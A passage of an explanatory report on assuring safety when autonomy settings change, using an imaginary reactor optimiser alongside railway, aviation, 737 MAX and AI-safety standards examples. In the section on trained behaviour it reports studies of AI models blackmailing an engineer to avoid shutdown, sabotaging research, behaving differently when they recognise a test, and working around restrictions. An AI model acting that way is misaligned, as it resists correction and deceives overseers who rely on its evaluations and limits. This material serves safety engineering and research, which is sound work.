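Murphy and colleagues lifted the argument as well as the analysis. They defined safety cases and reusable argument patterns in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They then proved that a pattern valid for one product remains valid for the product line, as long as the analysis inside it is lifted correctly.

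One test of the method used a model of a medical infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's body. Six optional features gave 36 valid configurations. The safety claim was that, once an alarm sounds, the pump delivers no dose until someone clears the alarm. A lifted search listed every alarm in the model and the features it depended on, and each alarm became a branch of the argument. One alarm, for an excessive dose rate, exists only on pumps that monitor the rate. A single run of a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a model, found no violation for that alarm in any of those pumps and so produced evidence for the whole group.

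Lean can confirm that the smaller claims imply the larger ones, but experts still have to judge whether the model matches a real pump. The pump's safety case was also partial, and the researchers designed it to demonstrate their own method. The model checker they used reports only one counterexample even if several configurations fail, so engineers would still have to find out which pumps are affected.

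A year later, the group extended the method to updates. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), Murphy, Viger and colleagues sort configurations into three groups after a change: "reuse" if the old assurance still holds, "recheck" if it may still hold, and "revise" if something is missing. New configurations always fall under "revise".

Chechik applies this to the driver-assistance system when its maker modifies the alarm system and adds adaptive cruise control, which requires the front radar and the alarm system. Of the 13 configurations that are then valid, the four without an alarm system keep their evidence, the six with the modified alarm system need rechecking, and the three with the new cruise control need new arguments. This saves work to the extent that the change is local. If a vendor retrains the reactor's optimiser, the change affects every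 configuration that contains the optimiser, and all the evidence about its behaviour needs rechecking.

### Options in railway signalling and aviation

Railway signalling engineers use three types of safety case under the European standard EN 50129. A generic product safety case covers a piece of equipment, such as a computer that controls signals and points, regardless of where a railway uses it. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as that computer with one country's signalling rules. A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as a particular station with its own track layout and data.

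Each safety case refers to the one below it instead of repeating it. It must also show that the installation meets the conditions attached to the lower-level case, such as a maximum cable length or a test every six months. These conditions play the same role as a contract's assumptions, but people usually write them in prose and check them by reading.

For the reactor, the generic product would be the optimiser with its approval gate. The generic application would be the optimiser on reactors of this type, with a condition such as "unsupervised only with the relief valve in service". The specific application would cover this reactor, its trip and its operators. A railway normally fixes the data for a station before trains run and treats later changes as engineering work. But an autonomy setting can change during a shift, so the specific case would have to cover every setting the operators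 can select.

DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, covers option-selectable software, in which a stored setting turns functions on or off. The developer must provide a way to prevent anyone from accidentally selecting an unapproved configuration. Code for an option that is off counts as deactivated code. The developer must show that this code cannot run by accident where the option is off, and must verify it for the configurations where the option is on. Deactivated code differs from dead code, which is left over by mistake, serves no requirement and must normally be removed.

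Removing unused code has risks too. Habli and Kelly note that some standards call for evidence that leaving unreachable code in place is less risky than taking it out. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells an optimiser for approval-only use could leave the closed-loop code in the product, but it would need evidence that no menu, settings file or update can activate that code, and could not rely on the customer's promise to leave the setting alone.

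### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

A feature can also depend on an option without anyone intending it. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing intended every aircraft to have an "AOA Disagree" alert, which appears when the two sensors' readings differ too much. Airlines could also buy an indicator that displays the angle. The supplier's display software activated the alert only on aircraft with this optional indicator, so most of the fleet had no working alert.

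Boeing's engineers found the error in 2017, some months after deliveries began, but the company concluded that it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a miscalibrated sensor crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to that one sensor. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors, because without it the crew of an earlier flight could not report the disagreement and mechanics had one less clue to the faulty sensor.

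The presence condition for the alert requirement was "every aircraft", but the software met the requirement only on "aircraft with the indicator". The first condition does not imply the second, so an automatic check would have found the mismatch if somebody had recorded the software's true condition. If the engineers had instead recorded their belief that the alert was always active, the check would have passed. Checking contracts can reveal a mismatch between two written conditions, but testing or inspection is needed to show that a written condition is wrong.

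A test of the alert on an aircraft without the indicator would have found this error. Large product lines have too many configurations to test them all, but testing every pair of options requires only a few. For ten on/off options, six well-chosen configurations include every combination of values for any two. Such tests can still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

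The same kind of error could easily affect an autonomy setting. Suppose the reactor's optimiser shows its frozen-sensor warning only in the window where operators approve its proposals. When the plant switches approval off, the window no longer opens, so operators don't see the warning and nobody is reviewing the setpoints. Engineers should therefore test every alarm and limit in each autonomy setting, including those that seem unrelated to approval.

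### Safety cases that change while the system runs

With all these methods, engineers finish the argument before anyone uses the product. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called ENTRUST for systems that reconfigure themselves in operation. Engineers write as much of the assurance case as they can in advance and leave placeholders for the rest. Each time the system reconfigures itself, the software generates the missing evidence and stores a new version of the case.

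One example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean and cannot contact its operators during a mission. Its controller chooses the speed and decides which sensors to switch on. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance. If a sensor slows down or fails, the controller updates a mathematical model of the vehicle, calculates which configurations still meet the requirements, and picks the best. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle must stop. Engineers can verify the stopping rule before launch, but evidence for the other requirements has to be gathered during the mission because it depends on how the sensors actually perform.

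To use ENTRUST, engineers need machine-verifiable models of the controller, the vehicle and the environment, a controller that someone has already verified, and a safe fallback that is always available. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the system under control and its requirements are correct. The method therefore provides evidence about the choice of configuration, but not about the soundness of the underlying equipment.

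A plant could use part of this approach for an autonomy setting. When the control system checks the trip and the relief valve before allowing the unsupervised setting, it could store the result and the dates of their latest tests as evidence for that period of operation.

The optimiser's error rate is much harder to update in this way than a sensor's rate, which the underwater vehicle can measure during its mission. A reactor with 0.5 hazardous setpoints a year would go a year without one about 60 per cent of the time, and at twice that rate it would do so more than a third of the time. A year without a hazardous setpoint could therefore be used to fill in the placeholder in the safety case without showing that the assumption behind it was true.

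## Why do these methods fail for learned components?

Engineers can verify the imaginary reactor's trip, relief valve and approval switch because somebody wrote down what each must do. The optimiser has no such specification for how it should choose setpoints. Training on plant data set its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns sensor readings into a setpoint. The usual methods for handling modes and configurations rest on five assumptions, all of which are doubtful for a trained model.

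| Assumption | Milling machine or process trip | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is complete | A document states what the equipment must do in each mode | Training data replace much of the specification |
| Each mode's behaviour is separable | Each mode has its own limits, which engineers can test separately | The same weights choose actions in every setting |
| Failures come from an identifiable part | A valve sticks, or a line of code is wrong | An error comes from many weights acting together |
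| The version is fixed | The program stays the same until someone changes it | Makers can freeze the weights, but retraining may change behaviour in every setting |
| The setting physically prevents excluded actions | The drive cannot exceed the mode's speed limit | This holds only if something outside the model enforces the setting |

### Training data in place of a specification

The requirements for a milling machine's setting mode, such as its speed limit, are short and exact, so an inspector can test each one and record a pass or a failure.

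Companies tend to use machine learning where they can't write requirements like these. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning development as replacing a detailed specification with representative data. Its main example is a program that finds road signs in a car's camera images. One high-definition frame contains more than six million values, so no data set can cover every possible input. The program might miss a stop sign or read 30 mph as 60. It might also recognise a sign but misjudge its position, so that the car stops on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

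Vague specifications also make safety targets vague. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), points out that the definition of a safety function depends on the specification. The reactor's optimiser might be meant to choose the most profitable setpoint that is safe for this week's feedstock. To test it, an engineer would need to know the highest safe setpoint for each feedstock. If the plant could calculate that quickly and reliably, it could program the limit directly instead of trusting the optimiser to respect it.

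A plant can be safe if its designers can specify what must never happen, even if they can't completely specify good behaviour. But a fixed limit, such as a clamp, can't stop a setpoint that is dangerous only under the plant's current conditions.

### The same weights in every setting

Let f be the model, x the sensor readings and g the gate between the model and the reactor. The setpoint that takes effect is g(f(x)). In the approval setting, g shows the proposed setpoint f(x) to an operator and passes it on only if the operator agrees. In the unsupervised setting, g passes on any proposal within the clamps. Switching approval off changes g but not f.

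Verifying the gate therefore shows which setpoints can reach the reactor, but not which of them the model will output. Suppose the clamps allow 140 to 160°C, and anything above 155°C is dangerous with the current catalyst. Only the model then keeps the setpoint at or below 155°C, and it computes that setpoint using all of its weights, so narrowing the permitted actions does not produce a smaller model that someone can verify separately.

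A maker of conventional software can identify the code that runs only in closed loop, test it there, and show that it never runs in a product sold for approval-only use. A neural network normally has no part that runs only in closed loop. TR 5469 lists the "non-separability" of particular behaviours among the problems of verifying AI systems.

The same model may make more mistakes in one setting than in another because its inputs change. In the approval setting, operators may reject setpoints that are merely odd, which keeps the reactor in conditions that resemble the training data. Without operator approval, the optimiser's choices may take the reactor into less familiar conditions. Suppose the optimiser makes a hazardous choice once in 100 decisions in familiar conditions and once in 10 in unfamiliar ones, and the unsupervised reactor spends a tenth of its time in unfamiliar conditions.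 The average error rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019, nearly double the rate in familiar conditions. With about 50 decisions a year, demands on the trip rise from 0.5 to 0.95 a year, and the trip needs a PFD of about 0.0001, at the edge of SIL 3.

A language-model agent may also receive the setting in its input. For example, Claude Code's auto mode nudges the model to keep working without asking questions. Changing the setting can then change the gate, the inputs and the proposals all at once.

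If the optimiser performs badly during unsupervised start-ups, the vendor may train it further on start-up data, which changes the weights that also produce its proposals in the approval setting. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, reject validating a general-purpose model and then fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task), because fine-tuning changes the weights and so makes the earlier proofs and validations obsolete.

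Narrow fine-tuning can have surprisingly broad side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper listed on the research page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, language models trained to write code with undisclosed security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. An optimiser that only predicts temperatures doesn't have such a wide range of behaviour, but a change that improves its performance at start-up could still make it perform worse in summer.

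Makers can design in some separation between settings. They could supply a different model for each setting, although each model would then need its own evidence. A method called modular pretraining, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in 2026, trains a language model so that knowledge open to misuse is confined to modules that can be switched on or off. This controls what the model knows, but an autonomy setting mostly concerns what the model does with ordinary knowledge, so the method would need to be adapted before it could help much here.

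### Does trained behaviour carry over between settings?

Shared weights would be an advantage if good behaviour reliably carried over between settings, because a maker could then correct a fault once and expect the correction to hold in every setting. The evidence from 2026 on whether it carries over is mixed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why some of Anthropic's older models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had used conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but it did not carry over well to models that acted through tools. A plant makes a similar change when it switches a system from advisory to autonomous operation.

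The first attempt was to train the AI on dilemmas like those in the test. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model only advised users facing ethical dilemmas, then worked just as well. Training on them improved what the model did when it had to act for itself. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety training also helped, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. These results are encouraging for someone who wants to move a system from advice to action.

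However, training on situations like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, which made the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. An assessor who saw only the test score would have overestimated how well the model behaved.

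Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was more pessimistic. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carried over in experiments on older models, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. Both concern a language model's values and character, and neither measured what happens when a customer switches approval off. An assessor therefore can't assume from them that good behaviour in one setting will carry over to another, or that it won't.

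Small details of the situation can also affect a model's behavior. In one test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Engineers would not normally list the assistant's name as a safety-related option in a feature model.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A language model that can tell it is being tested may also be able to tell whether a person will review its proposals. If the reactor's optimiser sees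 only temperatures, flows and pressures, it can't tell this, which is a good reason not to give it the autonomy setting as an input.

### Tracing failures and fixing the version

After the explosion at Bayer CropScience, investigators could identify the interlocks that staff had bypassed. At Boeing, engineers could trace the missing alert to the display software. Once engineers find the faulty part, they also know which configurations contain it and need rechecking.

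According to TR 5469, an engineer can work back through the code of conventional software to find out how it reached a decision, but this is harder with a complex trained model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break neural networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together. Lindsey says the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss what caused a decision.

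Engineers can often reproduce a failure that they can't explain. If they have the plant's recorded sensor readings and the exact model weights, they can rerun the optimiser to see whether it proposes the same setpoint. They can then vary the readings to find out how far the fault extends. These tests show where the model fails, but not whether a correction will create a fault somewhere else.

To keep such records useful, the maker has to fix the version. It can easily freeze the weights of an optimiser that it trains before delivery. For a language-model agent, the version also has to include the instructions, tools and any notes the agent keeps between tasks. These can all affect what the agent does, so a certificate that covered only the weights would leave out much of the product.

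Even when a model is frozen, the plant around it can change. A new sensor or a change of season can give the optimiser inputs unlike its training data, which engineers call data drift. A conventional trip still closes the steam valve at the same pressure, but the optimiser may start making mistakes even though nobody has changed it.

### Enforced and instructed settings

An enforced setting restricts the system from outside the model, for example through permissions or output limits, as a speed limiter restricts a lorry. An instructed setting is an input meant to guide the model's behaviour, such as the sentence "Ask before changing any setpoint". The model can fail to follow it, as a driver can ignore a speed-limit sign.

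An assessor could test whether the autonomy setting is enforced by replacing the model with a simple program that always requests the most dangerous action available. If the reactor still waits for approval, the setting is enforced, and the assessor can verify this without knowing anything about the weights. If the dangerous setpoint takes effect, the setting depended on the model following it. Machine builders rarely face this question because the speed limit in a milling machine's setting mode applies whatever the cutting program requests.

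AI products often combine both kinds. Azure's agent, for example, has to wait for approval before restarting something but not before sending an email. An instruction not to send emails might work nearly every time, but a risk calculation would require its failure rate.

Claude Code's auto mode is harder to categorize. Its classifier is separate from the model that writes the commands, and it is enforced in the sense that this model can't simply ignore it. But the classifier is itself a learned component that misses some dangerous commands, and it can't be verified the way a speed limiter can.

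Enforced settings also need careful design, because a restriction may block one action while leaving another route to the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions. For example, the reactor's optimiser might need approval to raise the temperature setpoint but be free to change the coolant flow. Reducing the coolant would also heat the reactor, and training that rewarded higher output might be enough to teach the optimiser to do this.

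Engineers should therefore start from the effect that requires approval and list every action that could cause it. On the reactor, this means finding everything the optimiser can write that affects temperature. This is feasible for a controller with twenty outputs but much harder for an agent that can run almost any command, because nobody can list all the commands that might delete a database.

### Why does a SIL claim not transfer?

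Because software failures are systematic, IEC 61508 relies heavily on the development process. Developers write requirements, design the software to meet them, write code to match the design, and test the code against the requirements. A higher SIL calls for more rigorous methods at each step. The idea is that careful people who check each step against the last will leave fewer dangerous errors.

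Training breaks this chain. Developers choose the data, the type of model and the objective, and an algorithm then finds the weights. Reviewers can check every line of the training program and still not know what the model will do with an unusual feedstock. No design document explains why a particular weight is 0.37, so reviewers have no specification to check it against.

Conventional methods still work for some of the software. According to TR 5469, engineers can review the libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations under IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an optimiser that runs on hardware and libraries suitable for SIL 2. As with the valve that its maker calls "SIL 2", this would not make the whole function SIL 2. The setpoint could still be wrong even if the optimiser calculated it dependably.

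An equally strict process for training would have to cover everything that shaped the model, including steps taken long before the vendor adapted it to a plant. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two language models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how a model should behave. A vendor that builds on another company's model might therefore document its own fine-tuning perfectly and still lack necessary records of the model's earlier training.

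A strict training process would also need a demonstrated link to dangerous failure rates. Even for conventional software, that link rests partly on engineering judgement, but engineers have decades of experience with such software in service. Developers have much less experience with learned components to help them show whether a given set of training practices deserves SIL 1 credit, SIL 3 credit or none.

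### What do the functional safety standards say about AI?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 mentions AI only as a way to correct faults while a program is running, and recommends against using it for this at SIL 2 and above. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* concluded in 2022 that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI. The revision then under way was not planned to cover AI either. Experts on AI and functional safety were jointly writing a separate document, which became TR 5469.

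TR 5469 classifies an AI component by its use and by how far existing methods can assure it. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint presents the classification as an example. The six usage levels in the classification could apply to the reactor as follows.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A neural network that decides when to shut off the feed |
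| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automated decisions | A network that helps diagnose a drifting trip sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that helps write the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automated decisions | A tool that helps write the trip's diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The optimiser, which changes how often the trip must act |
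| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated program that forecasts the plant's sales |

TR 5469 also defines three technology classes. Developers can build and review a Class I component under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for a Class II component, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction. No known methods can achieve it for a Class III component. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or Class III.

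At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class, and the AI may continue learning in service. At every other level, Class III components have no recognised route to acceptance, and the classification allows Class I and Class II components only if they learn offline, before entering service.

The optimiser appears to belong at usage level C, because TR 5469's example for that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. It stays at level C in every autonomy setting, although switching approval off may increase the demand rate tenfold. A plant therefore can't use the level to work out how much more protection it needs. A note also restricts level C to techniques whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the plant relies on the optimiser to make no more than 0.5 hazardous choices a year, a strict assessor could argue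 that its failure is critical and that level C doesn't apply.

Replacing the approver with a learned filter would be harder to justify. If the plant relied on the filter to block nine in ten hazardous setpoints, the filter would be making automatic safety decisions, which is level A1. A plant that installed a relief valve instead would not have to prove that a second learned component is dependable.

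TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so an assessor cannot certify a product against it. Its planned successor is TS 22440, a series of technical specifications. According to BSI, the series keeps the same scope, which covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions.

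Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is to contain the requirements, and the committee registered it as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which will contain examples, had reached the committee-draft stage by 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. Makers should be cautious about promising customers compliance with requirements that may still change.

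### Can narrow, frozen models be assured?

Many engineers would object that these difficulties mainly concern large models with open-ended tasks. A small model that no longer learns and takes only a few bounded inputs may be much easier to assure. TR 5469 supports this view. It allows for cases where engineers can analyse and verify learned parameters after training and then treat the model as Class I.

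Suppose training a simple optimiser produced the formula T = 130 + 0.5c + 0.1d, where T is the temperature setpoint in °C, c is the concentration of the feed in per cent and d is the age of the catalyst in days. If the plant accepts only concentrations from 10 to 20 per cent and catalysts up to 60 days old, the highest possible setpoint is 130 + 10 + 6 = 146°C. Simple arithmetic proves this limit, even though the formula came from data.

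Neural networks are harder to check, but some can be checked. A common type behaves like a patchwork of formulas, one for each pattern of units being on or off. A network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. Specialised programs can rule out many patterns at once, and they have been used to prove useful limits on the behaviour of networks of about that size. A language model, however, has billions of weights and can take almost any text as input.

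A proven limit also doesn't show that the setpoint suits the feedstock. For that, the plant needs evidence about the data and the training, and this is what AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is designed to organise. Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages. For the optimiser, they would be roughly as follows:

1. Scoping: describe the reactor, the optimiser's role and the hazards it could contribute to.
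2. Requirements: translate the plant's safety requirements into ones that engineers can test the model against, such as an error rate for each feedstock.
3. Data: decide what data the training and tests need, and show that the chosen data meet those needs.
4. Learning: train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verification: test the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
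6. Deployment: check that the reactor still meets its safety requirements with the model installed.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument for a safety case. If verification shows that the optimiser fails with cold feed, for instance, the engineers may have to revise the requirements, collect more data and retrain it.

AMLAS addresses the complaint about missing specifications by treating the data as part of the specification, with requirements of its own. It is still hard to know whether the data cover enough cases. AMLAS is also primarily for models that learn offline from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. Their method therefore supports the case for narrow models but doesn't offer a ready-made solution for Claude Code or Azure's agent.

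Many learned controllers, including the one at the ENEOS chemical plant, use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts AMLAS to this method. A reinforcement learning system generates much of its training data by acting, so developers can't simply prepare a labelled data set. Instead, they write plans for training and internal testing, and an independent team writes a verification plan. If training uses a simulator, the developers must show that it reproduces the real dynamics and covers the conditions the system will meet.

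Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its destination before running out of energy on at least 60 per cent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The collision requirement appears to allow a collision on up to a tenth of missions. These targets are useful for demonstrating the method but far less demanding than those for a process plant.

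Imrie and colleagues' discussion of requirements is directly relevant to autonomy settings. With supervised learning, engineers can often judge individual answers, such as whether the model identified a road sign correctly. With reinforcement learning, they usually have to judge whole sequences of actions, because a reasonable step can lead to a dangerous one. Imrie and colleagues also observe that a learned component's requirements overlap more with those of the whole system as the component gains control, so a controller that only steers a car needs different requirements from one that drives it.

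In the approval setting, engineers could set a limit on hazardous proposals from the reactor's optimiser, since an operator considers each one separately. In the unsupervised setting, they would also need requirements for sequences of actions, such as how the optimiser must recover after raising the temperature too far. Switching approval off would therefore mean returning to the second stage of AMLAS and verifying the optimiser again, even if nobody had changed its weights.

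## Does experience under supervision count as evidence for autonomous operation?

After running a learned optimiser in the approval setting for several years, a plant's operators may want to use the log of its proposals to justify switching approval off. Microsoft relies on the same kind of record when it advises switching its Azure agent to Autonomous for cases that consistently won approval. Such a log is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than its length suggests, because low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate and approval changes what the log contains.

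### How long must a clean record be?

Suppose an optimiser makes hazardous proposals at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−rT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, engineers need a clean record so long that an optimiser with a rate of r or worse would produce it at most 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

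The zero-failure rule divides 3 by the target failure rate to give the amount of failure-free operation needed for 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the target. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for safety functions that act on demand. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists 3,000 demands without a failure for a probability of failure on demand below 0.001, and 30,000 for a probability below 0.0001.

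The imaginary reactor's contracts assume at most 0.5 hazardous proposals a year. Supporting that figure takes 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 unit-years without a hazardous proposal, such as one reactor running for six years or six identical reactors running for one year. If the plant had no trip and relied on the optimiser alone to keep accidents below one in 10,000 years, it would need 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 unit-years, which would take a company with a hundred identical reactors 300 years.

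An optimiser has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing the six-year test. If its true rate were 0.5 hazardous proposals a year, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of making none in six years. The rate would have to be about 0.12 a year for the chance to reach 50 per cent. A plant can still support the claim after a failure if it observes for longer. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the general formula, which replaces the 3 with a larger number from a standard statistical table. With one hazardous proposal the reactor needs about 9.5 unit-years, and with five about 21.

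The ENEOS controller ran for four years without a problem attributed to the model, which by the zero-failure rule supports a claim of fewer than 0.75 such problems a year. This claim is modest, but the evidence comes from closed-loop operation, where no operator screened the actions first.

### Outcomes that approval hides

In the approval setting, the log records what happened after each accepted proposal, but not what would have happened after each rejected one. Suppose operators review 10,000 proposals from a group of identical reactors and reject 400, and the 9,600 they accept cause no harm. The zero-failure rule puts the hazard rate for accepted proposals below 3 ÷ 9,600, or about 0.03 per cent. But operators had already screened those proposals, and if all 400 rejected ones were hazardous, the optimiser's own rate is 4 per cent, about 130 times that limit.

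With about 50 decisions a year, a rate of 0.03 per cent would mean one hazardous setpoint in 64 years. Anyone who relied on this figure would conclude that a trip with a PFD of 0.0064 was good enough without an approver. At 4 per cent, the optimiser would write two hazardous setpoints a year, and with that trip the reactor would burst about once in 80 years instead of once in 10,000. A longer log would not help, because with ten times as many proposals and the same share rejected, the 0.03 per cent figure would fall to 0.003 per cent while the 4 per cent figure stayed the same.

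The plant can narrow this gap by finding out how many of the rejected proposals were hazardous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor allows the movement, later sensor data can show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Analysts then have to use data the car logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

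Similarly, engineers could put the logged sensor readings for each rejected proposal into a model of the reactor and check whether the setpoint would have caused a runaway. Suppose 30 of the 400 would have, 350 would not, and 20 are unclear. If they count the unclear cases as hazardous, the total is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. The plant could then claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.63 per cent. That is 0.32 hazardous setpoints a year, which is within the assumed 0.5.

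This review is limited by what the log records. An operator may have rejected a setpoint because a colleague phoned about a pump leak that no sensor recorded. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that a reconstruction depends on the model behind it and may not be definitive, and their calculations do not allow for wrong labels. They also found that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In their example, coarse data record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. A log that records only "rejected" has a similar weakness, because it does not separate dangerous setpoints from unprofitable ones.

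Engineers also need to check the accepted proposals, because approvers miss some hazardous ones. An accepted setpoint may have caused no harm only because the trip acted or an operator lowered the temperature an hour later. Ladkin and Littlewood require the record to include such masked failures, so the plant should count demands on the trip and later corrections as well as accidents.

### Changes in the operating profile

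A frozen model gets the same inputs wrong every time, but its failure rate can still change. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs the model gets wrong. The operating profile is the mix of inputs and how often each occurs. A failure rate measured in the approval setting therefore applies to the unsupervised setting only if the profile stays the same.

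Without an approver, the optimiser's own actions can change the profile even if each proposal looks safe. Suppose the optimiser tends to propose a setpoint one degree above the current one. In the approval setting, operators accept most of these proposals but reset the temperature to 146°C every few weeks. In the unsupervised setting, nobody resets the temperature, and after ten weeks it reaches 156°C, above the safe limit of 155°C for the current catalyst. None of the logged proposals was hazardous, so engineers reviewing them one at a time would not find the problem.

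People also tend to give a system easier work while they are supervising it. For example, operators may switch the optimiser off during most start-ups. Suppose engineers find no hazardous proposals in a log of 10,000, only 50 of which came from start-ups. The whole log suggests a rate below 0.03 per cent, but the 50 start-up proposals support only a rate below about 6 per cent. If start-ups account for a tenth of decisions once approval is off, the overall limit rises to 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 6, or about 0.6 per cent. Engineers can make this correction only for conditions that appear in the log.

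Microsoft's recommended two to four weeks of review would give a customer very little data on uncommon incidents. A type of incident that occurs five times a week would produce 20 proposals in four weeks. If all 20 repairs worked, the customer could rule out error rates above about 14 per cent, but not lower ones.

A software update normally restarts the count of operating hours. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, describes a fictional maker of temperature sensors. Version 1.4 of the software has run for more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure, well above the 300,000 hours that support a SIL 1 claim. The maker then sells the sensor, with new supporting chips, to a plant where extreme conditions are routine. The chips sometimes report four faults at once, which had never happened before. A memory buffer overflows, and the sensor fails about every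 two weeks. Version 1.5 fixes the fault but has to build up its own record.

If a vendor retrained the reactor's optimiser every three months, collecting six unit-years of operation on each version would take 24 identical reactors. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical methods that carry some evidence across an update if engineers can justify assuming that the update was an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for a retrained model, because retraining can change its behaviour in every setting.

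### "Proven in use" under IEC 61508

Under IEC 61508, software not developed to the standard may qualify as "proven in use" because of its operating history. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets the conditions and limits such claims to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The plant does not have to meet these conditions, because the reactor's optimiser is outside the safety functions, but they show what a strict assessor might require of a log from the approval setting.

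| Main condition for the claim | Does the approval log meet it for unsupervised use? |
|---|---|
| A description covers the software's requirements and its previous use | Only partly, because training data replace much of the specification |
| Records cover every combination of inputs, sequence and timing that the new use will involve | Unlikely, because sensor readings vary continuously |
| Those combinations occurred equally often in the previous use | Not if the operating profile changes |
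| The hardware and the pattern of demands are identical | The hardware can be, but the demands may differ |
| Evidence shows that the records are complete | Only if they include rejected proposals and masked failures |
| Engineers have analysed and tested the software on its hardware | They can do this before switching approval off |

IEC notes that the claim may be hard to demonstrate for software with analogue inputs, such as temperatures. Ladkin and Littlewood add that engineers must have detected every failure, that the likelihood of failure must stay constant, and that the software must not carry anything over from one run to the next that could affect the result. An optimiser that bases each setpoint on the previous one would need careful treatment to meet the third condition.

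Ladkin and Littlewood give a good reason for requiring identical conditions. A particular combination of inputs switches some software into a maintenance mode, in which its critical function routinely fails. The operating history usually contains no examples of this mode. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are almost the same as before. A log from the approval setting likewise contains no examples of unsupervised operation.

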